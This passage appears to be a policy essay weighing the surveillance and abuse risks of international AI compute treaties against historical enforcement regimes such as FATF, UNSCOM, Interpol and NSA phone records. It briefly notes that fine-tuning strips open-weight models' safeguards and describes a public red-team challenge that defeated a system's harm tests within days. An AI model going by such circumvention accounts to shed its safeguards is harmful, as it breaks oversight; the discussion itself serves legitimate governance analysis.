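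Even the smallest cap might cover a good deal of ordinary conversation. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per weight for each token. For a model that uses 100 billion weights at a time, that is 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 5 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s each, 100,000 H100s could process:

100,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 2.5 × 10⁸ tokens a second

That would give a billion people about 21,600 tokens a day each. Real services are much less efficient, but at a tenth of that rate each person would still get about 2,000 tokens a day, or 1,500 words. This is enough to ask a modest model a few private questions a day. A company running AI agents around the clock would need far more, so the records of most businesses would fall under the other rules.

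"Probabilistic" retention presumably means the system keeps a random sample. If it kept 1% of conversations, someone who had a hundred sensitive ones would have a 63% chance of having at least one stored (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). People who rely on AI every day would have to assume that the system had stored something private.

One of the plan's authors replied to the critic that the plan would still work with a much larger share of zero retention. If so, negotiators could raise the caps considerably, but they would have to accept more legal compute on which only real-time automatic filters could look for forbidden AI research.

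A participant in the same discussion hopes that competition would protect users. If published research left companies with similar models, they might compete on privacy instead. European governments that used AI for state secrets would also want to check that their neighbours were not listening. The critic doubts that foreigners would be allowed to use a service secure enough for state secrets, and would rather depend on start-ups than on governments.

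### The ban on new open-weight models

People can avoid data retention altogether if they run a model on their own machine. They need an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search for copies of the old ones.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models widen access to AI and make new research possible but are hard to govern. Nobody can recall the weights once a company has released them, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. The AI Futures Project adds that removing the safeguards takes far less compute than training a dangerous model from published code, so open weights would help terrorists and secret projects more than open research would.

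Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but denies that it has anything to do with surveillance, since officials would regulate the companies and leave users' computers alone. That is true of enforcement. But the ban would gradually remove the main way to escape surveillance, which is to run models privately, because those models would fall further behind the ones in monitored data centres.

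Few people run open models at home, but a medium-sized company can run one on its own servers to keep its data there, and some cloud providers sell private access to them. The critic compares this with encryption, arguing that if enough people use a private service, nobody looks suspicious for using it, and anyone who later has reason to fear their government can switch to it.

Alexander suspects the ban would be a smaller loss than it seems, because companies may stop giving away their best models anyway. He estimates that recent open-weight models cost over $100 million to train. If a leading model cost $10 billion in 2030, its developer would have much less reason to give it away.

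Plan A would replace open weights with published research, so that any company with enough compute could build a comparable model. Its designers forecast that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Alexander worries that a government might ban open weights but skip the rule about publishing research, which would leave a few companies with more control than they have now.

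Published research may also be a poor substitute for the weights when outsiders want to check a model for hidden loyalties. The AI Futures Project argued in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that training code and data are easier to audit than a model's weights. A reader replied that more of today's techniques for examining models need the weights than need the code and data. One of the project's writers conceded that the comparison was somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would also stay hidden under Plan A.

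The ban does not seem essential to the treaty. The author who offered to extend zero retention also thought Plan A would work without the ban. When another reader predicted that terrorists would then use open models to engineer pandemics, the author agreed that they probably would eventually, but hoped the world's defences might be good enough by then. The main reason for the ban is therefore to prevent misuse, and governments may decide to adopt one for that reason without any treaty.

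MIRI's draft does not need a separate ban, because nobody could train new advanced models, open or closed. People could keep using models they had already downloaded, which would stay roughly as good as those in data centres for as long as the halt lasted.

### From factories to homes

Neither design interferes with home computers today, because those computers are too weak to matter. But the gap between them and an H100 is smaller than the H100's price suggests. One of the drafters of the treaty that accompanied *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* wrote online that the best consumer graphics cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100, and that the biggest difference is memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, while a good gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5080 has 16.

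*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, estimates that data-centre chips were about three times as fast as consumer chips at training large models in 2025 and will be about five times as fast by 2035. At the 2025 ratio, MIRI's limit of sixteen H100s is equivalent to about 48 gaming cards, which is more than almost any home has.

Better training methods would change this. To prevent unmonitored hardware from ever doing more than sixteen H100s can do now, regulators would have to lower the hardware limit as fast as the compute needed for a given ability falls.

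| Limit on unmonitored hardware | When regulators reach it, if the compute needed falls threefold a year | When they reach it, if progress is ten times slower | Who would have to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | Now | Now | Cloud companies and large laboratories |
| 2 H100s | 1.9 years | 19 years | Small firms, university groups and some hobbyists |
| 1 gaming card | 3.5 years | 35 years | People with an ordinary gaming computer |

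If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the limit would fall to a single gaming card in about twenty months. Starting from a higher limit would only delay this. Aguirre's reporting tier begins at about a thousand H100s, and at the threefold rate it would fall to one card in a little over seven years. Faster gaming cards would shorten all these times.

The drafters left a safety margin when they chose sixteen H100s, so a gaming card would not suddenly become dangerous on any of these dates. But regulators would then have to accept a smaller margin or start controlling single cards. They can inspect a few chip factories and thousands of data centres without most people noticing. To control single cards, they would need records of shop sales, second-hand sales and repairs, and eventually a way to enter homes where the records looked wrong. Alexander says chip rules can avoid this kind of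 enforcement.

The third column shows that a research ban could keep regulators out of people's homes for decades if it slowed progress tenfold. The ban would reduce the privacy of a few thousand researchers, but Scher and colleagues think monitoring consumer computers would be wrong, so they have a strong reason to accept this trade.

Plan A also aims to slow the improvement of algorithms. It estimates that a cheat would need to link 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model today. Alexander says even the Chinese government could not do that in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, Plan A proposes considering either a limit on the number of devices, with permits that manufacturers could trade, or a requirement that consumer chips be unable to train AI. Alexander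 stresses that buyers would pay a tax at most and would not need a licence.

The estimate depends heavily on how well governments hold back better algorithms. If the compute needed fell threefold a year for five years, the cheat would need only 0.02–0.04% of the world's devices, or one to two million if there are five billion in total. Criminals have secretly taken over that many computers before, for instance with the Conficker worm in 2008 and 2009. But keeping them all working on one training run without their owners noticing would be much harder than infecting them.

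Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that somebody will probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another thought this unlikely, estimating that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, a chip limit would also slow the discovery of algorithms that could make home computers dangerous.

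Redesigning consumer chips to prevent AI training might not work. AI training and computer graphics both consist largely of multiplying and adding grids of numbers, so a chip that cannot train AI may also be bad at graphics. Manufacturers could make training slow without making it impossible, but people quickly got around a similar lock, Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining with gaming cards. Readers of Alexander's essay also predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any legal limit, and that regulators would respond by widening the rules. Some objected on principle to computers that restrict what their owners can run.

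A redesigned chip would be far less intrusive than a licence or a search. It would not have to report anything to anyone, as long as its designers built the restriction into the hardware instead of relying on software to detect suspicious work.

### Bostrom's and Caplan's warnings

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but somebody might draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The danger is greatest where police cannot reliably stop individuals, countries cannot reliably cooperate, and at least a few people would use the technology for destruction.

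Bostrom imagines that physicists had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and an electric current. Anyone could then have built a bomb in a kitchen, so governments could not have protected cities by guarding uranium. To show what preventing such attacks might require, he describes a worldwide system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers analyse the recordings, and officials look at anything suspicious. He does not recommend building this system now, and he discusses how a government might abuse it.

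Limits on AI chips require comparatively little surveillance because dangerous AI is still closer to a real nuclear weapon, which needs scarce materials, than to a bomb anyone could make in a kitchen. If one gaming card were enough to build dangerous AI, Bostrom's argument would support monitoring everyone who owned one. Plan A's designers hope to finish the safety work before that happens. The surveillance question is harder for MIRI because its proposed halt might have to last for decades.

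The economist Bryan Caplan is more worried about the people doing the surveillance. In *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter in a 2008 book that Bostrom co-edited, he argues that totalitarian governments have not lasted longer partly because later leaders often lose their predecessors' faith in the system, and partly because freer countries nearby show people a better life. New technology could help a regime choose loyal successors, and a world government would leave no freer country for comparison. Caplan also warns that people frightened of some other catastrophe might accept such a government as the solution.

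He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. He admits these are guesses, but they show how much he thinks depends on rivalry between countries.

Countries that joined a compute treaty would stay independent, with their own courts, armies and police, and could withdraw. By Caplan's reasoning, this makes a treaty much less dangerous than a world government. But if every country with advanced chips applied the same monitoring, nobody could escape it by using a foreign AI service. Plan A's supporters reply that a race could end with a single winner, which would be worse. Their plan to have many companies in several countries is a fair answer to Caplan, as long as governments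 carry out the parts that spread power.

*Plan A by AI 2040* forecasts that lie detectors will work reliably on people by the late 2030s, which would let leaders prove that they are not cheating on the treaty. It gives this about a 70% chance of happening in time. This should be a greater worry for people who fear a surveillance state, because a dictator could use the same machine to test whether officials, soldiers and possible successors were loyal. That would remove one of the weaknesses that Caplan thinks has brought such regimes down.

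The choice between these dangers depends on how bad each would be as well as how likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a treaty cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 5% but raised the chance of permanent tyranny from 5% to 8%. Someone who thought the two equally bad would sign, because the total risk would fall from 15% to 13%. Someone who thought tyranny twice as bad would refuse, because the weighted total would rise from 20% to 21%. The export-control specialist holds something like the second view and argues that a permanent tyranny could involve so much suffering that it would be worse than having no future at all. But if an unregulated race is more likely than a treaty to lead to tyranny, as MIRI and Alexander believe, both people should sign.

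## Limiting the powers of the enforcers

Even a treaty that never led to an airstrike would give officials powers they could use for other purposes. Scher and colleagues expect that narrow authority, control by several states and transparency would reduce that risk. Four earlier systems of inspection, policing and financial pressure had some of these safeguards, but governments misused all four.

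### Financial blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no police, and its standards are not a treaty. Its power comes from a public blacklist of high-risk countries and a grey list of countries it is watching closely. States that ignore the standards risk isolation from financial markets, according to the anti-torture organisation OMCT (2020). Many governments have rewritten their laws to stay off the lists.

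In 2001 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) issued Recommendation 8, which asked governments to stop terrorists from using charities. Some governments responded with burdensome licensing and intrusive audits of all charities, although terrorists rarely abused them, according to *FATF's Recommendation 8*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI. Banks also dropped charities as customers.

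Other governments deliberately used FATF's standards against their critics. RUSI's *Suppression Laundering* documented 126 targets in 34 countries between 2013 and 2023. Half were journalists, activists, opposition politicians and a few business people, rather than charities. FATF requires states to have the power to freeze assets on suspicion, and to set up financial intelligence units that can demand bank records. Some governments used these powers against opponents, or detained opponents for long periods before trial on money-laundering charges with little evidence. One Southeast Asian government executed an opposition figure in 2022 on charges that included terrorist financing.

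A coalition of charities persuaded FATF to revise Recommendation 8 in 2016 and again in 2023, but governments can still misuse the other standards. Daily Maverick (2023) reports that Zimbabwe, Mozambique and South Africa considered laws that threatened civil society and went beyond what FATF required. Only South Africa backed down. Human Rights Watch asked FATF to denounce Mozambique's draft law, but FATF stayed silent.

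### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Its inspectors could go anywhere at any time. Member governments lent and paid almost all of its staff.

UNSCOM monitored more than 300 sites, and in 1996 it began sending pictures from its cameras to Baghdad by radio. *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept ordinary Iraqi military messages, most of them unrelated to banned weapons. The American government did not tell either of the commission's successive chairmen. Officials went ahead after considering the risk that the operation would discredit arms inspections.

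Iraq had complained of espionage for years while hiding weapons programmes. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. The spying reports did not cause the breakdown, because they appeared after the inspectors had left. But Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, expected the reports to strengthen calls to abolish the commission, and the Security Council replaced it at the end of 1999. Iraq worked on banned missiles while the inspectors were away, according to the *Compendium*, in which the replacement body, UNMOVIC, set out the lessons it had drawn.

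The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors itself. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, described intelligence as a "one-way street" in a 2000 interview with Arms Control Today, *Anticipating Inspections*, meaning that governments could give the inspectors tips but would get nothing in return. He also said he would throw out anyone who also worked for another agency.

### Interpol notices

Interpol passes requests between the police forces of 196 countries. A red notice is a request to find and provisionally arrest someone, usually for extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political cases, but a government can accuse a dissident of fraud, and other countries then have to work out the real reason for the request.

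According to Amnesty International USA, a whistleblower supplied the thousands of files behind a January 2026 investigation by the BBC and the French outlet Disclose. Disclose reports in *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes* that Interpol's appeal body reviewed 194 files linked to Russia in 2024 and that nearly half failed Interpol's standards. Many of these cases probably came from complaints, so the share among all Russian notices may be lower. Disclose also reports that China has used Interpol notices against dissidents and Uighurs.

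Interpol's appeal body removed at least 322 notices in 2024, but JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) reports 86,000 active notices. Interpol also screens notices before circulating them. Red Notice Monitor's *Reform on paper* counts 45 staff screening more than 10,000 notices a year, or about one per person every working day. JURIST also reports that Interpol dropped some of its extra checks on Russia in 2025, and that some governments trace people through Interpol's messaging system instead, so the target has no notice to challenge. Interpol has been reviewing the appeal body's rules since 2025, according to ECBA's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), a set of proposals from European defence lawyers.

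### American phone records

After the September 2001 attacks, Congress let investigators demand business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the National Security Agency (NSA) used this law to collect the phone numbers, times and lengths of nearly all American calls. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because some of the records might be relevant. A secret court agreed, and renewed its order about every 90 days. It kept doing so even after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of the orders in 2013.

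In January 2014 an independent federal board could not find one terrorism investigation in which the NSA's bulk collection of US phone records had made a concrete difference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014). Three of the board's five members also concluded that the law did not authorise the programme, as the ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reported.

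Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could request those connected to approved targets. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticised the original programme, later reported that the NSA had only eleven targets in 2018 but still received 434 million records, including duplicates, from more than 19 million phone numbers. The smaller programme cost over $100 million in three years, and the board's review describes errors that recurred after the NSA tried to fix them. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019, and Congress let the authority expire in March 2020.

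### Narrow powers and less data

Governments got around the official purpose of all four systems. UNMOVIC recommends making an inspectorate's mandate as specific as possible and adjusting it later, because both sides will exploit vague wording. A limit on chips or FLOP meets this standard well, since officials cannot stretch a number as easily as the word "relevant". The research rules meet it less well because, under MIRI's draft, the division that enforces them can also change the definition of restricted research. A safer rule would let officials tighten a numerical limit quickly but require members to approve any new category of forbidden work. If a new kind of AI appeared suddenly, a temporary ban could cover it until members voted.

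Inspectors also cannot misuse information they never receive. If a device sends them only hashes and a yes-or-no result, an intelligence agency has little to search. But the Iraqi relays were supposed to carry only camera pictures, and Gellman reported that they contained hidden antennas. One former UNSCOM chairman doubted this because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. If Gellman was right, letting the host examine the equipment is not enough. The host could instead receive several identical devices, choose one at random to install and dismantle the rest. Both sides would also have to attend every repair, because the American engineers made repeated "maintenance" trips.

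### Who checks the inspectors

Control by several states mostly protects those states from each other and does much less to protect people from their own government. Nearly every country belongs to Interpol, but few governments will start a quarrel over another country's dissident. The United States and China might similarly overlook each other's domestic abuses to preserve a treaty.

Individuals need a way to appeal that doesn't depend on a government taking up their case. Under MIRI's draft, only member states can bring a dispute to the Executive Council. FATF's rules require that courts be able to review account freezes, but RUSI found that some courts never set a hearing date. In the phone-records case, the judges heard only from the government. Estlund Law's *Lyon, France* reports that Interpol's appeal body received 2,586 admissible requests in 2024, compared with five considered in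 1986. A treaty's appeal panel would therefore need enough staff to handle a sudden increase.

A treaty could require officials to tell people about decisions against them and show them as much of the evidence as possible. If the panel missed a deadline, a travel ban or the suspension of a chip licence would lapse. Returning seized chips automatically would be riskier, because a cheat could delay the hearing to get them back. The chips could instead stay in storage until the ruling, and the owner would receive compensation if the seizure was wrong.

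Published figures help outsiders notice when a power has grown. Official statistics showed how many phone records the NSA was still collecting after Congress had supposedly narrowed the programme. By contrast, Interpol publishes fewer than a tenth of its active notices, and RUSI had to build its own database of FATF abuses. A treaty body could publish, without naming anyone, how many sites it inspected, how many researchers it interviewed in each country, and how many of its suspicions proved wrong.

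Insiders exposed the phone-records programme and much of the abuse of Interpol, and anonymous American sources revealed the spying in Iraq. MIRI's draft would protect whistleblowers well in some respects, by cancelling confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offering them and their families asylum. But these protections are for people who report violations of the treaty or a serious risk of extinction. An inspector who discovered that a government was using treaty interviews to track its critics might not qualify, so the draft should explicitly protect people who report abuse by the enforcers.

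### Separating inspectors from police and spies

MIRI's draft does nearly the opposite of what the UN did after the Iraq scandal. American and Chinese inspectors would approve training runs on site, and the treaty's technical body would share everything it learned with both governments so that each could check the other's compliance itself. Both governments would openly receive much of the kind of information that American agents had to collect secretly in Iraq.

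One compromise would give both governments the result of every check, but the underlying data only when a check failed. The governments might trust an independent inspectorate more than they expect. Blix argued in *International inspections are now more vital than ever* that the UN inspectors in Iraq had proved more reliable than national intelligence.

Separation is harder to guarantee inside a country. FATF says that financial intelligence units should be independent, but in some countries police or prosecutors tell them whom to investigate. Police or prosecutors could also direct the national agencies that MIRI's draft would set up to watch researchers. A rule keeping the agencies' files from the police would help only where courts could enforce it.

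### A government that uses the treaty as a pretext

An authoritarian government could join a compute treaty and then charge a troublesome engineer with forbidden AI research. In China, the treaty would add little to the state's legal powers, because the government can already enter data centres, obtain chatbot records and detain researchers. The treaty would mainly give it a respectable excuse, as FATF's standards have given other governments.

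A weaker state could gain more, because it might receive a chip registry, monitoring equipment and a new agency to track researchers, with richer members paying part of the cost. RUSI found abuses of FATF's standards in a few democracies too, so elected governments would also need limits.

The treaty could also extend a government's reach abroad. Under MIRI's draft, Chinese officials could interview a researcher who had fled to France and still had relatives in China. The researcher's "home state" may supervise the interview, but the draft does not make clear whether that means France or China. Members could let researchers choose interviewers from a neutral country and have the host government supervise. They could also refuse to extradite anyone for a treaty offence unless a local court had seen evidence of chips, code or training. The host could still prosecute a violator it refused to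 extradite, and would have its own duty to stop forbidden research.

RUSI wants FATF to create a formal channel for complaints and to count misuse of its standards as non-compliance. A compute treaty could adopt the same rule, but China could veto a finding against itself, and other members might keep quiet to avoid losing its cooperation on training limits. Asylum and refusals to share information are more dependable because they do not need China's consent, but they would not help an engineer already in a Chinese prison.

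### How the restrictions would end

MIRI's draft has no end date. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but the restrictions would continue unless the Executive Council changed them. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once researchers have spent years solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious international AI project.

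In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how arms control and environmental treaties end. Most specify how a member can leave, but none of those surveyed defines how to tell whether the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke also graded seven ways to decide when to raise a compute limit. The grades covered accuracy, meaning whether the condition for raising the limit reflects a real fall in danger, and sovereignty, meaning whether states stay free to change course.

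| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
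| Enough progress on safety and social preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Members set the conditions later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the members would have to agree to them. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This would give experts time to work out what "safe enough" means while the restrictions are in force.

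A member could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, compared with twelve in MIRI's draft. Finke chose four months because the fastest large AI data centre so far took about that long to build, and members would want to respond if an outsider started one. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would not include a right to withdraw.

Good conditions for relaxing the limit are hard to write. In one experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A condition based only on the private test would have been met too soon. If the condition were instead a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could stage an accident. A good record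 with today's models is also little evidence that much stronger ones are safe.

### Ending too late or too soon

The two designs give opposite results if the United States and China disagree. Under MIRI's draft, both must consent to relax the limit, so either could prolong the restrictions indefinitely, and a country that withdrew would have to give up its AI chips. Under Finke's plan, both must consent to extend the agreement, so either could end it by refusing. A government that wanted to race would only have to wait for the agreement to expire, and companies could prepare for the limit to end.

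Iraq illustrates the danger of an emergency with no clear end. Many Security Council members expected UNSCOM to finish in about a year, but it worked for more than seven. Because Iraq had lied earlier, it was nearly impossible for it to prove that it had no banned weapons left, and UNMOVIC warns that trying to prove a negative leads to endless inspections. A treaty that required proof that AI posed no danger would have the same problem, so its conditions should be tests that somebody could pass.

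Ending the restrictions too soon could do far more damage than ending them too late, but that does not justify keeping them forever. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and each extra year of restrictions does half a unit through lost medicine, growth and freedom. Another year is then worthwhile if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Safety research might easily achieve that in the third year but not in the thirtieth.

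Officials whose jobs depend on the restrictions should not judge whether they are still needed, and neither should companies that would profit from ending them. Hans Blix, who led UN weapons inspections in Iraq, thought inspectors should report how much uncertainty remained and leave the Security Council to decide how much was acceptable. A compute treaty could have independent scientists assess the evidence and governments decide when to raise the limit.

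Members could also let the most intrusive powers expire before the limit does. The authority to interview researchers or track their jobs might lapse every two years unless members renewed it after seeing the published figures. The phone-records case suggests that the vote must be public, because a secret court kept renewing the 90-day orders, while the law's expiry dates forced Congress to decide in 2015 and 2020. Renewal should need only a majority, so that a state planning to cheat could not veto the inspectors' powers. Chip counts should continue for as long as the limit does.

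Finke expects members to raise the limit gradually. Three tenfold increases would take it from MIRI's 10²⁴ FLOP to Aguirre's 10²⁷, and members could study the new models before each increase. They should keep the increases small, because lowering the limit again would not recall a dangerous model that someone had already copied.
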